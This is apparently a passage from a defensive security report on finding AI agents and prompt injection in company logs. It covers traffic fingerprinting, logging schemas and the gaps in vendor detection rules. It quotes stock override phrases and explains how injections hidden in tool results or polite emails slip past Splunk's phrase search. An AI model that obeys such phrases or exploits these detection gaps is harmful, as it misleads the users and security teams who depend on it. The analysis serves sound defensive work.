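Suppose python.exe looks up api.openai.com at 10:00:00 and starts cmd.exe, a Windows shell, at 10:00:04. The lookup event records the Python process's ID, and the shell event records the ID of the process that started the shell. If the IDs are the same and the events come from the same computer in the right order, the SIEM returns a match. A simple chat program might make the lookup, and a build tool might start a shell, but a program that does both may well be an agent. The SIEM keeps the lookup long after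 the DNS cache drops it, so the rule could also catch the five-second script.

Canale and Soulis propose this rule but did not test it, so it has no measured recall or false positive rate. The rule also needs a time limit. A one-minute limit would miss an agent that looks up the name once and runs its first command an hour later, while a one-day limit would join unrelated events. A code editor with an AI assistant could match whenever its user opens a terminal, and approved coding agents would match constantly. The rule would miss local models, unlisted relays, and agents that edit files or send web requests without starting a shell. It would have caught SesameOp only if the process that contacted OpenAI had also started a shell to run its commands.

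### Why encrypted answers keep a shape

A company can't install Sysmon or Agent Detector on a visitor's laptop, but it may still be able to record the laptop's packets. Encryption hides their contents but not their size, direction or timing, and answers from language models have an unusual pattern in all three.

A model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that begins "Sure, there is a", whose tokens are 6, 6, 3 and 2 characters long, counting the comma and spaces. Encryption adds some overhead but largely preserves the differences in length, so an observer can measure these differences without being able to read the words. According to Canale and Soulis, Weiss and colleagues used such lengths in 2024 to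 reconstruct 27% of the answers they intercepted and to infer the topic of 53%.

The gaps between packets can also help identify the model, because some models compute tokens faster than others. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the typical gap ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. Size and timing can also be measured for each burst, which is an unbroken run of packets travelling in the same direction. Each burst has a total size, a duration and a pause before the next burst in that direction.

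Agents also produce larger traffic patterns. Zhang and colleagues recorded an agent creating an image. The agent sent some text, then nothing for a while, and then traffic surged as the browser fetched the picture. Traffic from a plain conversation was much more even.

### Telling models and agents apart in the laboratory

Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, recording 60,000 exchanges. From each recording they calculated 176 statistics about packet sizes, directions, timing and bursts, without using addresses or content. Eight statistics never varied, so they trained a classifier on the other 168 and tested it on prompts that were not in its training data. They also tested whether it could identify the type of prompt, such as summarising or writing code, and the type of task a team of agents was working on.

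The paper's abstract gives higher accuracies than its detailed results do, as the table shows. The detailed figures are safer to use because the paper describes the experiments behind them.

| What the classifier identifies | Random guessing | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (10 options) | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Type of prompt (6 options) | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of an agent team (10 options) | 10% | 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

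The abstract and the body also disagree on the number of agent-team recordings, with 2,838 in one and 3,970 in the other.

The 10 models were small, freely available ones with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. Despite the word "cloud" in the paper's full title, the researchers ran them on their own server, so the traffic never passed through the systems of a commercial provider such as OpenAI. The fingerprints also depended on how people used the models. Accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers wrapped the prompts in extra instructions, and to between 75.0% and 88.8% when they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

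Zhang and colleagues tested whether their system, AgentPrint, could recognise 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, such as a diagram maker and a research assistant. An automated browser sent them prompts designed to trigger their special functions, while another program recorded the packets. The researchers divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes travelling in each direction in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

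AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number,

*F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)*

which is high only if both are high. The researchers averaged it over the 50 agents. The score of 0.866 belongs to the easiest setting, in which every recording came from one of the 50 agents and the observer could also use traffic to other websites that the agent had caused the browser to load. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, the score was 0.824. When the researchers added recordings of agents outside the list, the two scores fell to 0.848 and 0.812.

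### From the laboratory to a company network

Both studies tested ways to identify which model or agent produced a piece of AI traffic. Neither tested whether a SOC could first find that traffic among the video calls, software updates, backups and everything else on its network. Pouryousef and colleagues gave their classifier only AI exchanges, already cut into separate recordings. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer knows which traffic goes to the provider and that the user talks to one agent at a time. Even in their harder test, the outside traffic was 428 recordings of other custom versions of ChatGPT.

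The precision formula from the first section shows why this matters. Suppose that one connection in 1,000 goes to an AI model, and that a classifier detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of its matches would be correct. These rates are invented, and there are no real ones to compare them with because neither study measured false alarms on ordinary company traffic.

The usual logs also lack the necessary detail, because a connection record like Zeek's gives only totals. In Pouryousef and colleagues' test, statistics on total volume and direction identified the right model only 30% of the time, while burst statistics did so 94% of the time. A SIEM cannot recover the bursts from totals, so a network sensor would have to analyse the packets and send the SIEM the result as a label.

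Providers have begun to disguise packet patterns, mainly in response to Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the topic of a prompt. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure now add random text to streamed answers to hide the token lengths, and Mistral does something similar, as Paganini reports in *AI chat privacy at risk*. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert fake packets. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, padding weakened the attack only modestly, grouping tokens worked well for some models but hardly at all for GPT-4o-mini, and fake packets used up to three times the bandwidth. None of these methods removed the signal completely, although Paganini writes that, in tests, Azure's own fix weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk.

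Each such change could immediately make a SOC's trained classifier out of date. Padding is probably less effective against AgentPrint, which can rely on long pauses and large files instead of the length of single words. But on laptops that a company manages, the process and hostname identify AI use more easily and link it to a particular program and user. Packet patterns are more useful as an extra clue for machines without security software or connections that hide the hostname.

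### What packet patterns reveal about employees

A company that collects these statistics to find unapproved AI services may also learn what its employees ask about. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models and could often identify prompts on a chosen topic almost perfectly. They report high precision even when other traffic outnumbered the target topic by 10,000 to one. Their target was much rarer than those in the other two studies, but their test also starts from traffic known to come from a language model.

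The agents people use can also reveal something about them. Someone who regularly uses a medical agent may be a doctor or may be ill. Zhang and colleagues tried to guess people's occupational group, out of about a dozen, from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. The participants only listed the agents they would use at work, and the researchers simulated AgentPrint's errors, so the test did not use the participants' own traffic.

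Agent Detector collects no prompts, but its hourly findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise companies to decide in advance how long to keep the records and who may search them. Under European data protection law, they would expect an employer to assess the privacy risks before installing such a detector on every laptop. French employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council.

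### Why these signals do not show an injection

Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark offers limited evidence that packet patterns can reveal attacks. "Adversarial requests" were one of its six types of prompt, and the classifier recognised 71% of them from the answer traffic alone. Of the prompts it labelled adversarial, 66% were. But a sixth of all prompts in the test were adversarial, and the figures imply a false positive rate of about 7%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were adversarial, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would be right about 1% of the time when it labelled a prompt adversarial. The category contained only ten different prompts, and the benchmark did not test instructions hidden in documents.

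Hidden instructions are even harder to detect from packet patterns. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email could make an employee's summary program give the wrong bank account number. The request would be slightly longer, but any extra text in the email would have the same effect. The answer would arrive as an ordinary stream of small packets, and it could be the same length as a correct one because the false account number can have as many digits as the real one.

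Evidence from the laptop has the same weakness. Whether an agent runs a command for its user or for a stranger, it is the same program, contacting the same service and starting the same shell. The command itself may look suspicious, but if the user might also have requested it, an analyst needs the text that the model read to find out who asked for it.

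## Getting prompts and model activity into the log

The best place to record what a model read is usually the application that calls it. In late 2025 Microsoft published a series on the design of such an application, a customer-support chatbot that uses OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In *Part 2*, Singh and Nagdev (2025) provide the logging code, which they describe as stubs for other teams to adapt. In *Part 3*, singhabhi (2025) provides the detection rules for Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

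### From the chatbot to Sentinel

When a customer sends a question, the chatbot prints a line of JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. It prints another line when the answer arrives. Azure's monitoring service collects everything the chatbot prints and stores it in the ContainerLogV2 table, with the JSON in the LogMessage column. Sentinel's rules can then query a field such as LogMessage.end_user_id directly. The table below combines the two records of one harmless request, with the long identifiers shortened.

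| Field | Sample value | What an analyst can ask |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:32:17 and 14:32:19 | When did this happen, and how long did the answer take? |
| request_id | a7c3e9f1… | Which records belong to the same request? |
| session_id | 550e8400… | What else happened in this conversation? |
| end_user_id | user_550e8400 | Who sent the prompt? |
| source_ip | 203.0.113.42 | Where did it come from? |
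| application_name | AOAI-Customer-Support-Bot | Which application handled it? |
| model_deployment | gpt-4-turbo | Which model answered? |
| full_prompt_sample | "What are the best practices for securing…" | How did the prompt begin? |
| prompt_hash | d3b07384… | Has anyone else sent exactly this prompt? |
| response_length | 847 | Was the answer unusually long? |
| security_check_passed | PASS | Did Azure's content filter block the request? |

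The "full_prompt_sample" field contains only the first 80 characters of the prompt, because Singh and Nagdev advise against logging whole prompts, which may include passwords or personal data. The hash is a short fingerprint of the whole prompt. A rule can use it to find exact repeats without the log storing the text, but changing a single character produces a different hash. Both fields cover only what the customer typed, so neither would include a hidden instruction from a document the chatbot read.

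"PASS" is weak evidence of safety because the code writes it whenever the model returns an answer without an error, even if an injection got past the content filter and worked. The code writes "FAIL" for any request that Azure rejects as invalid, so that result is ambiguous too. A conversation that is too long for the model can cause the same error as a blocked prompt.

The identity fields depend on how a company adapts the code. The demonstration version builds a user ID from the first eight characters of the session ID, so a customer who opens five sessions appears as five users. For real use, Singh and Nagdev recommend taking the ID from the user's login token. Their example reads the token without verifying its signature, so a forged token would put a false user ID in the log unless another part of the system checks it. The source address comes from a header that proxies add to web requests.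 A client can set this header itself, so the company's own proxy has to overwrite it.

Microsoft's *Part 1* explains how the log fits with Content Safety, which filters harmful text, and Defender for Cloud, which looks for attacks on Azure. The chatbot sends the user ID, source address and application name to Azure with each request so that Defender can include them in its alerts. Without them, an alert contains only the type of attack, the Azure resource, the time and the severity. Microsoft warns that a misspelled field name causes no error, so a company may not discover until an incident that its alerts don't identify the user. Copying the sample code could cause a similar problem, because the feature needs an API version from October 2024 or later and one of the snippets sets a version from February 2024.

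### Six rules for the chatbot

The descriptions of the six published rules do not always agree with their queries.

| Rule | Pattern in the description | What the query does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Three attempts in 10 minutes from a similar address | Counts Defender's injection alerts and returns addresses with three or more in a day |
| Content filter | Three violations by a user in one hour | Counts "FAIL" records per hour for the same user, session, address and machine |
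| Rate limit | Five blocked requests by a user in 10 minutes | Fails, because it refers to a missing column |
| New address | An address the user has not used for seven days | Fails, because it looks for columns in the wrong tables |
| Repeated prompt | The same prompt hash from five users in one hour | Matches the description |
| Malicious model | A model in use that Defender's scan has flagged | No query published |

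The injection rule counts Defender's alerts and does not read prompts, so it can't find an attack that Defender missed. Employees in an office often share one address, and three of them with one alert each would trigger the rule. In an indirect injection, the address would be the victim's, as with the recruiter and the CV.

The chatbot's own defences create another gap. Before it calls the model, the code searches each prompt for a few well-known injection phrases and rejects any match. Azure never receives the rejected prompts, so Defender raises no alert about them. The chatbot logs the rejection, but without the "FAIL" that the content-filter rule requires, so the most obvious injection attempts trigger neither rule. The log also lacks the reason for the rejection and the start of the prompt, because the formatter discards the fields that hold them. A team could fix this by adding those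 fields to the formatter, giving rejected prompts their own status, and writing a rule for that status.

The content-filter rule groups blocked prompts too finely. If a company runs the chatbot on several machines, three blocked prompts from one customer may reach three different machines and be counted separately. Grouping by user alone would avoid this.

Even if repaired, the rate-limit query would still need to separate users, because it adds up everyone's requests. It would also miss requests blocked by the chatbot's own limit of 20 a minute, because it reads Azure's log and those requests never reach Azure. The new-address rule compares the chatbot's users with the past week's company sign-ins. Once repaired, it would suit an internal assistant better than customer support, because it flags every user without a sign-in history, and customers normally have none.

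Identical prompts from five users are weaker evidence of a bot network, stolen accounts or an organised attack than singhabhi claims. Customers type "hello" and "where is my order" all day, so a busy shop would trigger the five-user rule every hour. Counting only blocked prompts would remove most of these matches, but also any attacks that the filter missed.

The malicious-model rule concerns model files, which can contain code that runs when a program loads them. It would combine Defender's scan results with evidence that someone is using the model.

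Three more queries join the chatbot's log to other records. One looks for a blocked prompt and a failed login by the same user and treats this as a sign of a compromised account, although one blocked prompt and a mistyped password would be enough to match. The query compares the user ID in the chatbot's log with the user's sign-in name. A company that follows the advice to log the ID from the login token would get no matches, because that ID is not the sign-in name.

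Another query pairs blocked prompts with Defender alerts about the same application and rates the result critical. It doesn't check that both concern the same user. The block and the alert may also stem from the same filter verdict, so the SOC could count one observation twice. The third query looks up each source address in a list of known malicious addresses.

The post gives no recall or false positive rate for any of these rules. It states that filter violations and rate-limit abuse produce very few false positives, and that 1% to 3% of requests typically fail in production, but it gives no data for either claim.

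### What records of use can catch

Usage records show who called which model, from where, how often and with how many tokens. Content records hold the prompts, answers, documents and details of tool calls. Usage records are much smaller and less sensitive, and they are enough for checking an address against a list. They can also be enough to detect the theft of cloud credentials to run models at someone else's expense.

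In *LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud security company Sysdig described intruders who stole credentials through a vulnerable web application and used them to reach models at several cloud providers. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The intruders also checked whether the account logged prompts, which is an event a SOC can look for.

Suppose someone steals the key that an employee's program uses to summarise supplier emails. The thief calls the model API directly, so the program's own log shows nothing unusual. The provider's log shows the same key used from a new address, perhaps at night, with a more expensive model and far more tokens than before. singhabhi gives similar examples of what Sentinel's behaviour analysis should report: a user who goes from 10 requests a day to 500 in an hour, an application that suddenly switches to a more advanced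 model, and a user who signs in from Seattle and sends requests from Moscow ten minutes later.

Fixed usage thresholds soon become outdated. A sample rule that Elastic published in 2024 flags cloud accounts with more than one request or response of over 8,000 tokens in a day, but an agent may now send 100,000 tokens in a single call. A query in Microsoft's series looks for 50 requests in an hour from one address, which a single agent session can reach. Comparing an account with its past use is more reliable, provided that each program has its own identity. If ten programs share a key, their normal use is mixed together, and the log can't show which program leaked the key.

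A thief who uses a stolen API key sparingly could stay within the normal range of use. Usage records are also poor evidence of prompt injection. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* suggests that a sudden rise in tokens could be a clue that a support bot received a large hidden prompt, but says the cause could also be too much retrieved material or an overly long answer.

### Elastic's common fields

Microsoft's rules depend on the field names of one chatbot, so a company with other AI applications has to normalise their logs before using the rules. Elastic began working on common field names for AI logs in 2024, after an experiment that Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* describes. A small proxy between Elastic's AI assistant and the model recorded requests and answers and sent them to Elastic's SIEM.

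The prototype shows why field names also need definitions. Its "prompt_tokens" field counted characters. English text has about four characters per token, so a rule with a limit in tokens would have matched prompts about a quarter of the intended size. The prototype also logged only the last message of each request, so an analyst would have had to reassemble the conversation from earlier records.

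Elastic chose Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, for its first full integration because Bedrock's logs can include prompts, answers and filter results. The integration converts these to fields whose names begin with "gen_ai". Elastic's proposed list of fields is much more detailed than Microsoft's single pass or fail, with separate scores for prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules) and fields for any action that a policy triggered. Elastic notes that the Bedrock integration does not fill all of these fields, and a rule can't use an injection score unless a detector has supplied one.

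One of Elastic's sample rules searches the answer text, which Microsoft's chatbot does not log. The rule returns users who received at least three answers in a day containing the phrase "I cannot provide any information about", since they may be probing the model for secrets. It misses refusals that are worded differently or written in other languages. Because it depends on refusals, it also misses attacks that succeed on the first try.

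AI gateways also name their log fields differently. Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* presents an add-on for Splunk's SIEM that converts the logs of two gateways, LiteLLM and Bifrost, to common fields.

### OpenTelemetry and OCSF

Two open standards aim to make this conversion unnecessary. OpenTelemetry is a project that defines how software records its activity, mainly so that engineers can find faults and slow operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models. A span is a record of one operation with a start and an end. For a model call, the span must include the type of operation and the provider, and it may also include the model, the conversation identifier, the number of input and output tokens, and why the answer ended. It has no fields for the end user or the source address, so a company has to add both before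 a SOC can find out who sent a prompt and from where.

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not record prompts, answers or the developer's instructions by default, but should let the application's developer turn this on. OpenTelemetry gives three reasons: storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. The details of tool calls are also optional, so a default log could show that an agent used a tool to send email, but not the recipient or the message.

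These conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June so they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status on August 21 and that the new repository had no official release. Existing software is supposed to keep its old field names unless a developer switches to the new ones, so two applications in the same company may both follow the conventions and still use different field names in their logs.

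The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes version 1.8.0, from March 2026, which added AI fields. lmodel's *Class* page shows that these fields extend three existing event types, which cover API calls, access to stored data, and programs that start or change. The new fields describe the model and the context of a message. lmodel lists nine fields for that context, including the AI's role, the application, the service, an identifier and the token counts, but none holds the prompt or the answer. A company could put the text elsewhere in the event, but a rule written for the standard would have no standard field to check for it. Tenzir's *message context* documents a development version in which even the token counts are optional.

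The table shows how four designs record the same facts.

| Fact | Microsoft's chatbot | Elastic (2024) | OpenTelemetry | OCSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | end_user_id | gen_ai.user.id | Not among the model-call fields | Not among the AI fields |
| Model | model_deployment | gen_ai.request.model.id | gen_ai.request.model | ai_model |
| Tokens in the prompt | Not logged | gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | prompt_tokens |
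| Text of the answer | Not logged | gen_ai.completion | gen_ai.output.messages, off by default | Not among the AI fields |

Elastic based its field names partly on OpenTelemetry's, but the two sets have since diverged, for example in the token fields. OCSF may become more influential than either, because member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, backed it in December 2025. Its ratification as an international standard is planned for June 2026. AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together.

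### What official guidance asks for

The US standards institute NIST sets out general requirements for logs in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Each record should establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. The log records from Microsoft's chatbot nearly meet these requirements without storing a whole prompt, but "PASS" is a poor record of the outcome.

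Guidance specific to AI recommends more logging. In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the NCSC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners tell organisations to log inputs such as prompts, within the limits of privacy law, so that they can audit and investigate misuse. David C's later advice extends this to full outputs and tool use.

None of these three documents includes a query that a SOC could load into its SIEM, because they set goals for every kind of system and a query needs the table and field names of a particular one. Vendors supply ready-made queries, but Microsoft's examples show that a SOC should test them with planted events before relying on them.

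### How much space full text takes

Logging everything a model reads is expensive for agents, because an agent usually resends the conversation so far, including the documents it has read, with every call. Suppose that an agent sends 100,000 tokens in each call and makes 50 calls per session. At about four bytes per token, each call takes 400 KB, so

*400 KB × 50 calls = 20 MB per session*

A company with 1,000 sessions a day would store 20 GB a day, or 1.8 TB over 90 days, before compression. At 1 KB per call, usage records for the same sessions would take 50 MB a day, 400 times less. Long prompts can also exceed a logging system's size limit for one record, according to OpenTelemetry.

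Most of the 20 GB is repeated text. If 98% of each call repeats the one before, a log that stores repeated text only once holds 100,000 tokens for the first call and 2,000 for each of the other 49, or 0.8 MB per session instead of 20 MB. The log must then preserve the order of the pieces so that an investigator can reconstruct exactly what the model had received before a particular tool call.

Singh and Nagdev suggest a different way to reduce logging in busy applications: keep the closing record of every failed request but of only 10% of successful ones. This works badly for detecting injection, because a successful attack ends in a "PASS" and the log would lose 90% of those closing records. The method also distorts any dashboard that compares passes with failures. If Azure blocked 1% of requests, the remaining records would show a failure rate of about 9%.

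### What redaction takes away

Customers put names, addresses, medical details and passwords into prompts, and an agent may add whole documents that its user never intended to share with the SOC. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this text separately and logging only a reference to it. Analysts could then search usage records every day, and a smaller group could open the text when an alert justified it. OpenTelemetry's conventions do not yet define a standard format for the reference, so each company has to build its own link between the SIEM and the text store.

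Redacting sensitive details before storage can also remove evidence. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes a summary program give the wrong bank account number. If a redaction tool replaces every account number with "ACCOUNT", the email and the summary appear to agree. Similarly, if the tool removes email addresses and web links, an analyst investigating data theft can no longer tell where the agent sent the data.

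A company can avoid some of this loss by replacing each value with a consistent code. The correct account number might become "ACCOUNT-1" and the false one "ACCOUNT-2", so an analyst can see the mismatch without reading either number. The company must protect the table or key that reverses the codes, and the records still concern identifiable people.

The chatbot's prompt hash offers less privacy than it appears to. It uses MD5, a public algorithm, without a secret key, so anyone with access to the log can guess a short prompt and check whether its hash matches. A secret key would prevent this for anyone who doesn't have the key. But the same record also contains the first 80 characters of the prompt, so a key would do little to protect short prompts.

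Companies also have to decide how long to keep the text. Some intrusions, like the SesameOp one, last for months before anyone investigates. In such a case, a company that deleted prompts after 30 days but kept usage records for a year could still list the accounts that had called a model in the early months, but couldn't find out what the model had read. The company could preserve the text of a suspicious session by copying it to a case file before the deletion date, but only if an alert flagged the session in time.

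## Searching prompts for known attack phrases

Once prompts are logged, the simplest way to look for injection is to search them for phrases attackers often use. Splunk publishes one such search, *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection*, for companies that run Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. It includes the full query, so anyone can work out by hand which sentences it matches. Splunk warns that harmless matches are common but gives no recall or false positive rate.

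### Five groups of phrases

The query searches the text of each logged request for five groups of English phrases, ignoring case. A group scores 1 if any of its phrases appears and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Sample phrases | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Override | "ignore", "disregard" or "forget", soon followed by words such as "previous instructions" or "the rules" | Yes |
| Jailbreak | "jailbreak", "developer mode", "no restrictions" | Yes |
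| Probe | "show", "print" or "repeat", soon followed by words such as "system prompt" or "the text above" | Yes |
| Persona | "you are now", "pretend to be", "act as if you" | No |
| Weak | "you must", "from now on", "act as", "hypothetically" | No |

The query returns a request if any of the first three groups matches, or if at least two of the five do. With the scores written as *o*, *j*, *p*, *r* and *w*, in the order of the table, the condition is

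*o = 1, or j = 1, or p = 1, or o + j + p + r + w ≥ 2*

If the first three scores are all 0, the total can reach 2 only when the persona group and the weak group both match, so the count adds only this case.

A few everyday prompts show how the condition works in practice.

| Prompt | Groups that match | Returned? |
|---|---|---|
| "I always forget the rules for commas" | Override | Yes |
| "How do I turn on developer mode on my phone?" | Jailbreak | Yes |
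| "Print the text above in bold" | Probe | Yes |
| "Act as a tax adviser. You must answer in French" | Weak | No |
| "Act as if you were a tax adviser" | Persona and weak | Yes |
| "You are now a support agent. From now on answer in French" | Persona and weak | Yes |
| A supplier's email that asks for a different account number in the summary | None | No |

The sentence about commas matches because the override group accepts any of three verbs, followed by a gap of up to 30 characters, a short word such as "the" or "your", and then "rules", "instructions", "prompt" or "context". The first tax adviser prompt contains two listed phrases, but both are in the weak group, so it scores 1. The second contains one phrase but scores 2, because "act as if you" is in the persona group and "act as" is in the weak group. Splunk could remove this double count by not matching "act as" in the weak group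 when "if" follows it.

The email in the last row is the only attack in the table, and it scores zero. An injection can state what the attacker wants in the polite language of an ordinary business email, without mentioning rules or instructions.

### One phrase, many rows

Programs resend the conversation so far, including Claude's answers, with each request to Anthropic's API, and the query joins all the text it finds in a request before counting matches. If a customer writes "you are now" in the first message and Claude answers "you must" ten messages later, the two phrases give the request a score of 2. The query then returns the request, although it would not return either message alone.

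Resending also produces duplicate results. If an employee asks about commas at the start of a conversation that takes 50 calls, the query can return 50 rows for that one question. Splunk tells analysts to look for repeated attempts by the same user after a refusal, and they could easily mistake these rows for such attempts. An analyst should check whether the phrase is in the newest message before concluding that the user tried again.

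The results table contains the time, the user, the model, the machine and the prompt text. It leaves out the five scores, so the analyst has to find the matching phrase by eye. It also leaves out the role of each message, which Splunk says to check, and the model's answer, so the analyst has to open the original log record to see them. The user column can mislead because it shows the identity that called Bedrock, which may be a person but for a customer-support chatbot would normally be the chatbot's own account.

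### A search for hunting

Splunk ships the search switched off. Once turned on, it runs every hour on the hour and covers events between 10 and 70 minutes old. The 3:00 p.m. run covers 1:50 to 2:50 p.m., and the next run's window starts at 2:50. The ten-minute delay presumably gives slow logs time to arrive. By the time an analyst sees a match, an agent may have finished its work long ago, so the search is not useful for stopping an attack in progress.

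The search also creates no alert. Splunk classifies it as a hunting search, so an analyst has to look for its results in a table. The results don't add to the risk score that Splunk can keep for each user. Splunk's *Suspicious AWS Bedrock Claude Activities* lists seven searches, and this is the only hunting search among them. The other six look for anomalies such as unusually large prompts, heavy token use and risky tools. A hunting search seems the right choice because the phrases match so easily. A company can also exclude its own known false positives through a filter that Splunk leaves empty for this purpose.

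Splunk's label for the attack is a worse choice. Splunk maps the search to Process Injection, T1055 in MITRE's catalogue, a different attack that shares only the word "injection" with prompt injection. MITRE's *Process Injection* defines it as running code in the memory of another live process, which can hide the code from security software or give it higher privileges. MITRE has a suitable entry, AML.T0051, in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, and a sub-entry, AML.T0051.001, covers indirect prompt injection.

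Six of the seven searches carry the Process Injection label, including the one that counts tokens. Many SOCs use MITRE's numbers to chart which attacks they can detect. If a SOC turned these searches on, its chart would show several detections for process injection, an attack on computer memory that none of the searches looks for, and perhaps none for prompt injection. A company can fix this by changing the label in its own copy of the searches.

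### Which part of the request the query covers

The query searches only the "text" field of each content block in each message, so it can't find attack phrases elsewhere in the log record. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the logged input as the request body sent to the model. If AWS logs that body as the program sent it, several kinds of text are outside those fields.

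| Text | Location in the request | Covered by the query? |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, sent as a text block | messages, content, text | Yes |
| User's message, sent as a plain string | messages, content | No |
| Main system prompt | system | No |
| Tool result, sent as a plain string | messages, content, content | No |
| Tool result, sent as a text block | messages, content, content, text | No |
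| Plain-text document | messages, content, source, data | No |

Plain strings may be the most common of these gaps. Anthropic treats a string as shorthand for a single text block, so Claude receives the same message either way. But a string has no "text" field, and the query discards any request in which it finds no text. The basic examples in AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* all send the user's question as a string. A developer who copies one could build a chatbot whose prompts never appear in Splunk's results, even when they contain an obvious injection.

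The query would skip most system prompts because the main one, which holds the developer's instructions, has its own field outside the messages. This is mostly helpful, since Splunk names system prompts as a major source of harmless matches. Developers write "you must" and "act as" all the time. The query can still match some developer instructions, though. AWS lists support for system messages in the middle of a conversation, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* shows that these sit among the ordinary messages. Sample conversations that a developer supplies to guide the model also sit there.

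The gap for tool results is more serious because it would hide indirect injection. When an agent uses a tool to open an email, the program returns the email to Claude inside a tool result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* nests the result's text one level deeper than the query searches. AWS's Converse interface, which works with models from several companies, also nests tool results, according to *ToolResultBlock*. A supplier's email could therefore contain the most famous injection phrase and produce no match. If a simpler program pasted the same email into a user message as a text block, the query would find the phrase.

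This is at odds with how Splunk presents the search. Soto writes in *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* that the search targets instructions that don't fit the application's system prompt, a pattern typical of indirect injection. The query doesn't compare the two, and it couldn't without the system prompt. Splunk's description also tells analysts to check whether a phrase came from a retrieved document or a tool, but the query is likely to miss phrases from those sources.

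The search can also miss long requests. AWS includes request bodies of up to 100 KB in the log record, but stores larger ones in separate files and leaves only a reference in the record. The limit is roughly 25,000 tokens, which an agent can easily exceed. Even if Splunk collected the separate files, the query would probably discard them, because it requires the caller's identity, which AWS keeps in the log record with the reference. Calls through bedrock-mantle, Amazon's second address for the service, produce no such log.

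These conclusions come from documentation, and actual logs may differ. Splunk reports that the query passed a test on sample data, so it works for at least one form of request. A SOC can check which forms the query detects in an hour by sending a harmless test phrase as a string, a text block and a tool result, then running the search.

If the test confirms the gaps, the SOC can add the missing locations to the query. The text should be available in the logs, since Soto reports that another search in Splunk's set, which looks for passwords and keys in the logged input, found them in the output of commands that Claude had run. The wider query should record where each match came from, because a phrase in a tool result deserves more attention than the same phrase in a developer's example. It will also return more harmless matches, since agents read style guides, security newsletters and manuals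 that are full of rules and instructions.

### Phrase rules against trained detectors in 2025

Some detectors learn from examples instead of using a list. Developers train a small language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, and the model gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Hodgkinson and Davis, in *LLM Security*, tried this at Splunk before the phrase search existed. They argued that injections can be written in too many ways for a simple rule to catch, so they exported logged prompts from Splunk, ran them through Protect AI's detector, and wrote the verdicts back as a new kind of log. Their example shows the detector catching three injection attempts, which is too few to measure its accuracy.

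Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, ran a larger test of three open-source tools. They built a chatbot that answered questions about documents, then wrote 11,000 prompts that made it reveal its system prompt, 1,000 for each of 11 attack types. The test also included 1,000 ordinary requests.

| Tool | When it raises an alarm | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
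| LLM Guard | A trained detector flags the prompt | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | Any of its four checks flags the exchange | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | Phrase rules match, a secret word leaks, or two other checks agree | 83.8% | 0.0% |

Both Rebuff and Vigil include a list of phrases as one of their checks, so the researchers could measure phrase matching alone. Vigil's rules caught 24.8% of the attacks and Rebuff's caught 33%. The researchers had expected 27.3%, because only three of the 11 attack types contained a plainly written instruction to ignore earlier ones. Vigil caught fewer because some prompts used a verb missing from its rules. Rebuff's list also lacked that verb, but its looser comparison caught some altered spellings. These percentages depend on the mix of attacks the researchers chose, so they are a poor guide to how many real attacks a list would catch.

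The scores for whole tools also somewhat overstate how well they work. The researchers improved Rebuff before calculating its result, and they tuned several thresholds on the same prompts they used for the test. Rebuff and Vigil both hide a random "canary" word in the system prompt and raise an alarm if the word appears in an answer. As supplied, this check caught almost nothing. Rebuff's version worked much better once the researchers told the model when to reveal the word.

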